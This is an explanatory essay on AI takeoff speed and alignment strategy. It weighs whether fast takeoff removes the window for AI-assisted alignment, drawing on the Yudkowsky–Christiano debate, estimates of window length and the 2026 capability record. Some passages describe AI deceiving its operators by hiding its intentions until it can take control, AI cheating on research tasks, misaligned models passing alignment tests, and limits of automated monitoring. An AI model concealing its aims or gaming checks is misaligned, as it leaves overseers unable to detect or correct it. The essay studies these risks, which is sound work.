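# Whether fast AI takeoff both removes the time for AI-assisted alignment and makes present preparation useless

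## What the argument says: takeoff, AI-assisted alignment and present preparation

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. No one yet knows how to do this reliably, and it may well be harder for systems far more capable than any human. Many plans for aligning such systems therefore rely on a period in which AI can do much of the research but cannot yet escape human control, and they leave a large part of the problem until then. If AI moved from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months, that period might be too short to use, or might never come.

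A takeoff too fast for AI to help with alignment has two conflicting implications for people who work on alignment today. Their work matters more, because the work humans do in advance is all there will be. But the same sudden change might produce systems so unlike present ones that this work does not apply to them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise both points in a short essay for the Global Priorities Project. They advise researchers to direct today's safety work mainly at fast takeoffs. People will do much less safety work in total if takeoff is fast (a slow takeoff might bring hundreds of times as much as had been done before), so an extra piece of work should have a larger effect. They also warn that early safety work is nearsighted. No one knows quite what form advanced AI will take, so specific work today may turn out to be no help. The essay does not discuss how this warning affects the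 advice. But if early work is least applicable when takeoff is fast, researchers who follow the advice will be working where they may do the least good.

### Handing alignment research to AI

An aligned system has goals that fit the values or interests of people, including those who build and run it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies still have no clear method for training such systems. Checking whether the training has worked is also getting harder. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

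Automating alignment research means having AI systems do all of the work, from generating and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for wanting this in *AI for AI safety* (2025). AI developers will be able to use enormous amounts of AI labour to make AI more capable, so if alignment research still depends on human labour, it will fall behind unless people hold capability back for a long time. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use vast computing power to multiply its work and align more capable systems step by step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which AI agents begin with empirical experiments and take over the main responsibility for the research once they outperform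 humans at every relevant task.

AI systems have begun to do some of this research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems working on their own have already produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, though they still cheat on some tasks and fail others outright. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measure, by which the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the higher-level directions.

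The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, objects that full automation of alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that will do all the remaining alignment research is itself the last piece of alignment work, and if that AI has the wrong goals, no human is left in the process to correct them. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but calls reliance on an automated process to keep people safe a "Hail Mary". The plan therefore still requires humans to finish a crucial part of the problem before the handover, so work done in advance is useful even if everything else goes to schedule.

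The plan depends on a window, the period when AI can do much of alignment research but cannot yet defeat human oversight. Carlsmith describes a slightly wider "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, provided people can get that work out of them, but have no workable way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures, such as stronger computer security, extend the sweet spot to more capable systems. Carlsmith separates two ways of missing it. The sweet spot may not exist, because any AI capable enough to help is already capable enough to take over, or progress may cross it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Either way, the result is a no-window world, where the window is absent or too short to use.

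Present preparation means the techniques, evidence, institutions and trained people produced before the window would open. Carry-over is the share of this preparation that still helps with the systems that arrive after takeoff.

### The argument in four steps

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability in almost all areas. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it fast when it takes months, weeks or days, and slow when it takes years or decades. "Fast" describes duration and nothing else. With these terms the pessimistic argument about present work runs as follows:

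1. A fast takeoff leaves no usable window.
2. A fast takeoff makes today's techniques, evidence and institutions inapplicable to the systems that arrive.
3. So present work cannot help in no-window worlds.
4. So people should aim present work at worlds that have a window.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises. Their joint claim is that fast takeoff removes the time for AI-assisted alignment and leaves almost none of today's preparation useful. The remaining steps are inferences, which have gaps even if both premises are true.

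One gap between the premises and step 3 is that the window for AI-assisted alignment could also be missing in a slow takeoff. This would happen if Carlsmith's sweet spot does not exist because any AI capable enough to help is already dangerous. Premise 2 covers only fast takeoffs, so it gives no reason to dismiss present work in that case, when researchers might have years to adapt their techniques without AI help.

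Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. It also requires that present work make a real difference in worlds with a window, where many others may be working on the same problems. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a slow takeoff many alignment problems will show up early, in systems that do not threaten anyone's survival, and industry will work on them for its own reasons. Someone preparing for a slow takeoff therefore has to guess which problems industry will neglect. The four steps also leave out work that changes the odds of a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a researcher choosing a technical project may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but someone choosing a strategy should not, because the strategy may affect how fast takeoff is.

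Premise 1 depends on how long the window would last and how much AI researchers could get done in it. Premise 2 combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Alignment techniques might stop working after a sudden gain in capability. Evidence from today's models might be irrelevant to later ones, or relevant but insufficient. Laws, institutions and advance plans might fail for reasons that have little to do with how the AI works. Steps 3 and 4 depend on whether, in a fast takeoff, present work gains more value from the scarcity of other work than it loses by carrying over less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with abrupt takeoff, and Paul Christiano, the writer most associated with gradual takeoff, disagree about much of this because they expect different things to happen on the way to superhuman AI.

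### Speed and discontinuity

Writers on takeoff often use "fast" to describe both a short duration and the arrival of a new kind of system. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates "fast" takeoff with a sudden rise, perhaps caused by a single key insight that turns mere pattern matchers into something truly intelligent. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) separates the two properties. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a median forecast of about three years for AI to go from 20% to 100% automation (the 10th percentile is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5), which niplav finds quite fast even if not very discontinuous. Davidson's interval also ends at full automation, roughly where takeoff in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense begins, so two published "takeoff speeds" may measure different periods of AI development.

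A discontinuity, or jump, occurs when new AI systems differ greatly in ability or inner workings from those just before them, with no intermediate systems to learn from. A jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (months or less) | AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up tenfold, with each generation a modest improvement on the last | Developers rebuild the basic design of an AI system, and the new one passes human ability soon after it starts to learn |
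| **Slow** (years or decades) | New generations arrive over many years, and each helps people make the next one safe | Researchers discover a technique with quite different inner workings, then need years to scale it up |

The case of a fast, continuous takeoff comes from Chan and colleagues, who ask what happens once AI does all AI research. The answer depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, because each round of improvement enlarges the automated workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. No step in the calculation requires a new kind of system. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are thin, and a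 shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. The case also counts as fast only if the gap between human-level AI and AI far beyond that level is fairly small. A gap equal to one year of progress at today's rate would close in less than a year, but a gap equal to ten years of progress would take more than a year.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which sets out the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers a small historical parallel for fast, discontinuous takeoff in AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. AlphaZero's learning curve contained no massive break. But the program was more than the earlier AlphaGo with extra training. DeepMind had taken the design apart and reassembled it, and the new system had a much steeper learning curve. The jump was between designs, so a graph of one system's training would not show it.

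The slow, continuous case is close to what OpenAI has said it hopes for. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of the company's reasoning by two outsiders who do not fully accept it, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The slow, discontinuous case gets less attention. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, points out in *takes on takeoff* that a new technique might work very well at once or might take a long time to scale up to the level of the best existing systems. If it takes years, people have years to study the new kind of system, though much of what they learned from the old kind may be of little use. Gao adds that smooth growth in an input such as computing power can still produce a jump in what a system does, so steady investment is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be continuous.

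The loss of the window can follow from speed alone. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would take a year to cross the range of ability that makes up the window. At ten times the pace it crosses in about five weeks. More generally the window lasts *W*/*s*, where *W* is its width in months of progress at today's pace and *s* is the factor by which progress has sped up. Countermeasures that keep more capable systems under control increase *W*, and a deliberate slowdown reduces *s*. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the new systems resemble the old ones. (How much research would fit into five weeks is harder to say, since the automated researchers would be working fast too.)

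Speed is much less of a threat to whether present techniques carry over to later systems. If a technique works on one system and on its slightly better successor, it works whether the successor arrives after a year or after a week. In the reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, continuity is preferable even in a relatively fast takeoff for this reason, since one generation can help align the next as long as the two are not too far apart. Present techniques become useless only if later systems differ in kind, for example by reasoning or generalising in ways their overseers did not plan for. Not every jump would produce such a difference, and Gao allows that some could leave a system's internal structure largely intact.

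Even in a continuous takeoff, many small steps add up, and the systems at the end may be very different from today's. This is equally true of a slow takeoff, but there researchers have time to revise their techniques as they go. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect this later work, done with a much better idea of the threat, to be several times more valuable than work done now. A fast, continuous takeoff thus makes present techniques less useful indirectly, by removing the chance to update them, unless AI systems can update them as fast as the takeoff proceeds.

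Institutions are more exposed because they depend partly on having time to react. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if governments began only once the dangerous capabilities existed. They conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate the preparations when evidence arrives. This is nearly the reverse of step 3, since on their account rapid progress makes advance planning more valuable.

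A jump is more dangerous to both the window and carry-over, and Gao's post includes a compact list of the reasons to care about one:

- Alignment techniques that worked before the jump may stop applying or become much less effective.
- Research done before the jump is less likely to transfer, because something is qualitatively different afterwards.
- People may feel safe when they are not.
- There may be little time, or less than none, between a warning shot (a frightening incident that people survive) and the final catastrophe.
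- It becomes harder to coordinate and slow down.
- It becomes harder to know when the catastrophe is near.
- Techniques in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones break, because they depend on there being no big jump in capability.

Gao thinks the list captures about 90% of what he cares about when people discuss fast and slow takeoff, and that most of that is its first item, the failure of existing techniques. So for him, at least, the debate about takeoff speed is largely about whether existing techniques will carry over.

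The item about supervision concerns the window. His example is recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to judge the work of a somewhat more capable system. It is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight, which let weaker supervisors check stronger systems, often with AI help. A big jump makes that difference in capability large. It can also remove the window. If the last system before the jump is too weak to do alignment research and the first system after it can already defeat human oversight, no system ever falls inside the window, even if many years separate the two.

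A large enough jump could therefore make both premises true, and the joint claim is most plausible when "fast takeoff" implicitly includes one. A forecast that automated research will go very fast supports premise 1 but gives little support to premise 2 unless there is a separate reason to expect a jump.

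## How Yudkowsky and Christiano see takeoff and the purpose of present work

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that there is a separate reason to expect a jump. He thinks general intelligence has a threshold, and that an AI that crosses it will soon far surpass every earlier system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that the threshold exists. He expects AI to become useful gradually, and to change the economy drastically before anyone builds a system that could overpower humanity. The fullest record of their disagreement is a written dialogue (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) in which they debate Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and then try, with little success, to find something to bet on.

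### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would have almost as great an effect. If so, the world will already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrive. *Takeoff Speeds* defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

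Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy was growing at 3 or 4% a year when the two men talked, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. The research group AI Impacts lists his test alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Christiano's test measures economic growth, while Bostrom's definitions measure how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. An economy could double in four years while AI was still below human level, and AI could then go far beyond human level in a few months. Christiano would call that takeoff slow, though it is fast by the standard of months or less.

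The test also depends on how quickly people put AI to use. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might develop gradually for years and hardly affect output until shortly before it dominates the economy. A reply to the post works out when this would happen. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total rises from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1, so the economy roughly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes it slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the one-year doubling comes first.

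In the dialogue Christiano also describes takeoff in terms of the speed of AI research, which bears more directly on alignment. At some point AI will make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take another six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months, and all but the first of them into the last six. Each system would still be only somewhat better than the one before. Gradual progress in Christiano's sense therefore guarantees intermediate systems but may leave little time to study them.

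### Why Yudkowsky expects a threshold

Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful AI will have precursors, but he doesn't think it follows that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have had a good part of the effect. Physicists in Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had a critical one, and the almost critical pile produced no useful power. The Wright brothers had no earlier aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the speed. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. DeepMind built AlphaGo largely from known techniques, and it still broke the trend in Go.

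He gives several reasons why AI could behave like this. One is that an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that can hide everything has reason to act, so a small gain in ability could take the operators from seeing a well-behaved system to losing control of it. Another reason is that rules and institutions limit what moderately clever AI can change. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes years. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI is capable enough to ignore the rules, at which point he expects the world to end.

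His third reason is self-improvement, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Similarly, an AI just below the threshold for sustained self-improvement would make a few improvements to itself and stall, while one just above it would keep improving.

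The comparison shows how a small change can produce a large change in the outcome, but it is less informative about speed. At a factor of 1.001, a reaction needs about 700 generations to double. That can take moments in a reactor, but it would take nearly sixty years if each generation were a month of AI research. To argue from the chain reaction to a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky needs both the threshold and either short cycles of improvement or a factor well above 1.

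Christiano doubts the comparison for another reason. Human researchers are already improving AI, so AI labour adds to progress already under way. He argues that when AI's contribution overtakes the human one, the two will be about equally fast, and AI should still need something like a year to become twice as useful. He would find it strange if AI remained a minor contributor until the day it could double its own ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied that he could not translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own picture, in which a team somewhere has an odd and powerful prototype that nobody has used to automate research.

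### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. If AI development resembles this, a system slightly short of human generality might be nearly useless, and the next one might be able to do almost anything.

Christiano answers in *Takeoff Speeds* that natural selection never favoured usefulness. Chimpanzees are bad at science because success at science did not help their ancestors. When a process selects for one quality, others can change abruptly as side effects, and the human capacity for technology may have been one. AI developers do select for usefulness. If generality is useful, they will build a crude form of it early, even if it is slower or more expensive, and then improve it step by step.

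Yudkowsky thinks this explains why evolution took the path it did but doesn't refute what that path revealed. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time. The genes that separated humans from their ancestors spread because they helped with stone tools, water-carrying and outwitting other people, yet the resulting brain could also design nuclear reactors. He argues that small changes in design can therefore produce large gains in generality in at least some places, and that AI developers might come across one, whatever they are selecting for. He says that in his earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he tried to use historical observations like this one to set a lower bound on how much cognitive ability a given investment can produce. He complains that Christiano offers no alternative curve relating investment to ability, only a reason why the historical one may not apply.

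The complaint has some merit, because a reason to doubt an analogy is not evidence for smooth progress. But the chimpanzee case is a single example, which shows that a jump in generality is possible but not how likely AI developers are to make one. The disagreement depends on whether partial generality is useful. If it is, developers will build and sell many systems on the way to human-level AI, as Christiano expects. If general ability only becomes useful when nearly complete, developers who select for usefulness will not produce the intermediate steps.

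Money is Christiano's other reason to expect such steps. Abrupt progress, he says, usually happens where few people were trying. Before AlphaGo, individual programmers often set the records in computer Go, and then a large laboratory arrived. He expected AI to attract trillions of dollars, with so many competitors picking up every easy improvement that nobody could leap far ahead. (His view would move towards Yudkowsky's, he said, if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.)

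Yudkowsky replies that money often goes to the wrong place. The Wright brothers' work cost very little compared with what the world spent on transport, as did the first atomic pile compared with all military research. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype came from a neglected part of the field. Christiano drew a warning about large leads from his own investments. He had bet that competitors would erode the chipmaker Nvidia's advantage, but over the previous year Nvidia's shares had risen 70% while the semiconductor companies he had chosen instead rose 50%. He liked the bet even more for the following year.

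### How far apart they are

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and opens with a long list of agreements. Christiano thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. Once AI has a large impact on the world, he expects it to transform the world beyond recognition within years rather than decades, with a real chance that this takes only months. He also thinks there may be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone of the danger in time. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of the debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

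Yudkowsky allows for considerable gradual progress before the decisive system arrives. He would have been only mildly surprised if, ten years after the dialogue, AI had become a big industry without reaching general intelligence. He could imagine self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar market in artificial companions. He found it very plausible that general ability would first appear in a system cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. He granted that the decisive system might emerge from a crowded, profitable industry that advances by small improvements, although he called this unlike most of the history of technology and expected everyone to die in that case too.

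Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about how long the useful interval would be. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. Christiano thinks that if a system can transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and that the earlier one will have existed years before. According to a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, they differ over how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more capable than people. The window for AI-assisted alignment would be at that stage.

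The shared ground made betting difficult. Christiano was willing to predict that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would earn under $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised whether Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He makes confident predictions only about what happens once an AI crosses the threshold, when he thinks it will be too late to collect on a bet. Christiano objected that someone whose theory predicts so little beforehand should not claim credit when surprising things happen. This is a fair point about track records, but it does not make the theory false. Because the theory predicts so little before the threshold, even years of ordinary progress can be only weak evidence against it.

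### What each view asks of work done now

Yudkowsky argues that alignment is hard because people cannot undo a failure on what *AGI Ruin* calls the first critical try, the first time they run a system able to take over the world. He accepts that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but denies that they will find every problem they need to solve that way.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to seem aligned, which only fairly capable systems will do well. If we guess, for lack of better information, that this problem appears midway through the sequence of problems, about half of the others will first arise after AI has become able to hide them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which problems are coming, recreate them in the right form, and find solutions that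 still hold in the real system. Yudkowsky thinks this will be hard but does not call it impossible. Early evidence may also mislead, according to the concealment argument in the dialogue, because operators may take it as good news when a system starts to avoid actions they would object to.

Yudkowsky also thinks that aligning a weak system is not enough. Other developers will soon catch up, so somebody needs an AI powerful enough to stop them from building a dangerous one, and that AI has to be safe the first time anyone uses it. On this view, present work has to produce a nearly finished solution for a kind of system no one has yet seen. He thinks the field is not on course to do so.

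Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks people can learn more before it. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and current methods for understanding the inside of a neural network do not meet existing standards, so there is plenty to try, fail at and improve. Researchers can also study deceptive behaviour in advance, and solving it would let them study the problems it hides, which they might otherwise never notice. Christiano also does not expect capable systems to hide their abilities for long, because training continually rewards impressive results and selects against systems that hold back.

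Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding flaws in them and proposing changes. He expects this help to start small, well before AI can double the pace of AI research, and to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it can. He says Yudkowsky's arguments about rapid self-improvement account for AI speeding up AI research but not alignment research.

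For Yudkowsky, a technique developed today is useful only if it transfers directly to the first system that could take over. For Christiano, it need only help with the next generation of systems, whose developers will use AI assistance to work out what the following generation needs. Early work can then be necessary even if little of it transfers to the last generation. However, a single failure along the way, such as one undetected deceptive system, can spoil all the work that follows.

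Christiano also sees value in present researchers doing more than making a start. He writes that no current plan is likely to work without a great deal of revision, and that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, the world would be much better off with a plan that at least looked sound on paper. He thinks there is a substantial chance that the problem will emerge quickly, so his view supports some of the same advance work as Yudkowsky's.

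In the 2022 post on what it means to work on alignment, Shlegeris argued that who does the rest of the work also depends on takeoff speed. In his fast-takeoff scenario, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people already worried about extinction do most of the alignment research there will ever be. Like researchers in an ordinary field, they try to answer a technical question. In his slow-takeoff scenario, they also have to guess which problems industry will neglect.

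Shlegeris applied this to several well-known alignment proposals. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model behave badly and train it on them. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person solves hard problems with the help of several copies of an AI, and developers then train the next AI to reproduce the result. He had come to think that people would use simple versions of all these methods without prompting. A company training a model to answer questions will already be using its existing models for that, so it will naturally use them to help judge the new one. Research on such methods is then partly a way to forecast what industry will do and where it will fall short. He was less sure that companies would push the methods to their limits.

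If he is right, a present-day technique is less valuable in a slow takeoff than it looks, because someone else would have invented the simple version anyway. One reader of the post objected that commercial pressure removes only the problems customers can see. The reader argued that a company that trains a model on people's approval may teach it to hide its faults, and that industry will not work on the hidden ones however slow takeoff is. Shlegeris replied that users do notice when a widely used system is slightly at odds with their interests, as many did with Facebook's news feed, and that small AI disasters would make the danger more obvious. The tests reported by Pistillo and colleagues, which failed to distinguish deliberately misaligned models from ordinary ones, fit the objection better than the reply. Industry may well fix faults that users notice, but no one has a commercial reason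 to look further when a model passes every test.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer on chimpanzees, suggests that settling the dispute would change little about safety work, because even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. That is plausible when deciding whether to prepare at all, but much less so when choosing a project, because Shlegeris's two worlds differ in who will do the rest of the research and which problems they will leave alone.

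### The record to late 2026

Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of his book with Nate Soares, Clara Collier observes that AI has spent plenty of time in that range, and that its progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws (regular relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it). Christiano's 2021 prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks was more accurate.

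The evidence is also relevant to the chimpanzee argument, because partial generality has turned out to be useful. Language models perform at expert level on some tasks and fail surprisingly at others, yet they have been worth a great deal to their users. Yudkowsky can answer that these systems are broad but shallow, as he described the models of 2021, and that deeper general intelligence is still to come. That answer becomes less convincing with each year that "shallow" systems take over more expert work, though no single year's progress would refute it.

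Broader measurements look gradual too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave a rate of about 15 points a year and reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Progress therefore sped up without a sudden jump, and the most capable models of 2026 have stayed close to the trend.

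A single benchmark can look entirely different. ARC-AGI-3 places AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, in *ARC-AGI-3*, the best leading model scored 0.50%. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for that model on its standard test software. (A score of 99.9% from the same day relied on memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, so it is not comparable with the March figure.)

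These two records are compatible. An index that pools many tests moves only a little when one of them moves a lot. Designers of new benchmarks also tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, so scores start near zero and can rise a long way once systems begin to succeed. And when a task requires many correct steps in a row, a steady gain in reliability produces a sudden gain in the score. On a 50-step task, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in about 8%, and at 99% in about 61%. ARC-AGI-3 is more complicated than this, but the arithmetic shows how modest gains in reliability at each step can produce a rise like the one in 2026.

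Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% on the benchmark in July, was an intermediate system that people could learn from. But GPT-6 Astra doubled that score less than six weeks later, which shows how little time there may be to learn from such a system. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that the decisive technology might begin with no great improvement on existing tasks and then advance much faster on some less popular ones. The 2026 results superficially resemble this pattern, but they fit Christiano's expectations equally well, so they give little reason to favor either view.

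Christiano's economic test has so far been less favourable to him. By late 2026 world output had come nowhere near doubling in four years. A four-year doubling that began now would end in 2030. If AI started a one-year doubling before then, takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if the Capabilities Index had risen smoothly. In 2018 it seemed that gradual technical progress and a slow economic takeoff would occur together, but they may not.

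All of these measurements come from a period in which people still direct AI research, and a smooth record up to this point is consistent with both theories. In Yudkowsky's theory, takeoff is like a chain reaction, whose behaviour below the threshold does not show how it will behave above it. Christiano's theory predicts that research will speed up visibly while AI takes over the remaining work, so the index, if it measures the right abilities, should bend upwards again before full automation. Another bend would be evidence for his account of how automation begins. The speed of progress after that depends on the returns to automated research, which we cannot infer from a trend produced mainly by human direction.

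## Whether fast takeoff removes the period for AI-assisted alignment

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that a fast takeoff leaves no usable window. As before, the window's length, now written *W*, is *G*/*s*, where *G* is the gap in ability that the window covers, measured in years of progress at today's pace, and *s* is the speed-up.

Nobody knows *G*. If it were two years (an illustration, not an estimate), the results would be:

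| Speed-up (*s*) | Length of window (*W*) | Two-week cycles of human review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | about 17 |
| 5 | 4.8 months | about 10 |
| 10 | 2.4 months | about 5 |

Faster progress shortens the window but never closes it. If the gap *G* is two years at today's pace, progress would have to be more than 24 times as fast for the window to last less than a month. A discontinuity can close the window even at today's pace, because *G* is then nearly zero.

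*Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, a critique of the plan to have AI align more powerful AI, describes one way a fast takeoff could remove this period. Researchers might find an algorithm that takes AI straight to superhuman ability in a single training run. The post cites games like Go, where programs that practise against themselves can reach superhuman strength within hours or days. This shows that training can cross the human range very fast, but it is weak evidence that the same will happen with general research ability, because a Go program learns whether it has won at the end of every game, and most research gives no such quick and certain answer.

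### How much research fits into the window

AI would do much of the alignment research in a 2.4-month window, which would be far too short for human researchers working alone. If alignment research speeds up by a factor of *a*, the window allows *a* × *W* of it, measured at today's pace. When *a* equals *s*, this equals *G*, so a two-year gap allows two years' worth of alignment research whether crossing it takes two years or two months. A fast takeoff reduces the total only if alignment research speeds up less than capability research.

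It may well speed up less, because some of the work does not go faster when AI gets better. People have to read the results, companies take time to reach decisions, and an experiment that tests how a system behaves over a month takes a month. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction *h* of the original work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times as fast, then

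*a* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose *h* is 20% and the rest of alignment research speeds up as much as capability research does. At *s* = 3, alignment research goes 2.1 times as fast, and the eight-month window allows about 17 months' worth of research. At *s* = 10, it goes 3.6 times as fast, and the 2.4-month window allows less than nine months' worth. The automated part might run faster, since capability research has delays of its own. But even if AI did its part instantly, *a* could not exceed 5, and the shorter window would allow at most a year's worth of research.

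This has started to happen in ordinary software work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Monitoring is under similar pressure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic can keep up with the volume because people read so little of it, which is safe only if the automated reviewers pass on the transcripts that most need human review.

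One reader of the superalignment critique thinks the difficulty of checking AI research is the strongest argument against the plan. Developers can only train AI to produce research that looks good to the people judging it. Those people then need a lot of time to tell good research from research that only looks good, and they need more time if the AI is better at hiding its mistakes. The reader guesses from intuition that AI is unlikely to speed up alignment research by more than a factor of three, and could even slow it down if mistakes get through. At a factor of three, alignment would keep pace with capability at *s* = 3, while the window at *s* = 10 would allow about seven months' worth of research. Another reader replied that better tools, such as probes that detect when a model is making things up, could make checking much faster.

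Alignment research also has to compete for computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development. For the research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that the company cautions against treating these shares as more than an imperfect guide to its priorities, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

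Companies could raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety when the period for AI-assisted alignment begins. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, discussed this in an interview with Wiblin. Every major AI company's safety plan involves such a shift, but none has committed to a particular fraction. Competitors may be moving fastest at that point, so that is when a company would lose the most by keeping its promise.

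### How fast progress might become

In the same interview, recorded in October 2025, Cotra estimated that a year or less might separate the automation of AI research from uncontrollably powerful AI. She was not confident of the length, and elsewhere in the interview spoke of a window of twelve months, two years or six years. Her window starts when AI automates AI research. AI could become useful for alignment before then, which would make the time for AI-assisted alignment longer than she estimated, or after, which would make it shorter.

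In 2025, the philosopher Will MacAskill's best guess was three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger explosion. If his best guess is treated as an average speed, it matches the first two rows of the table, with windows of eight and 4.8 months. MacAskill thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence are unlikely, so he expects a period in which people can use a lot of AI labour to align the next generation of models. The superalignment critique is a response to this claim.

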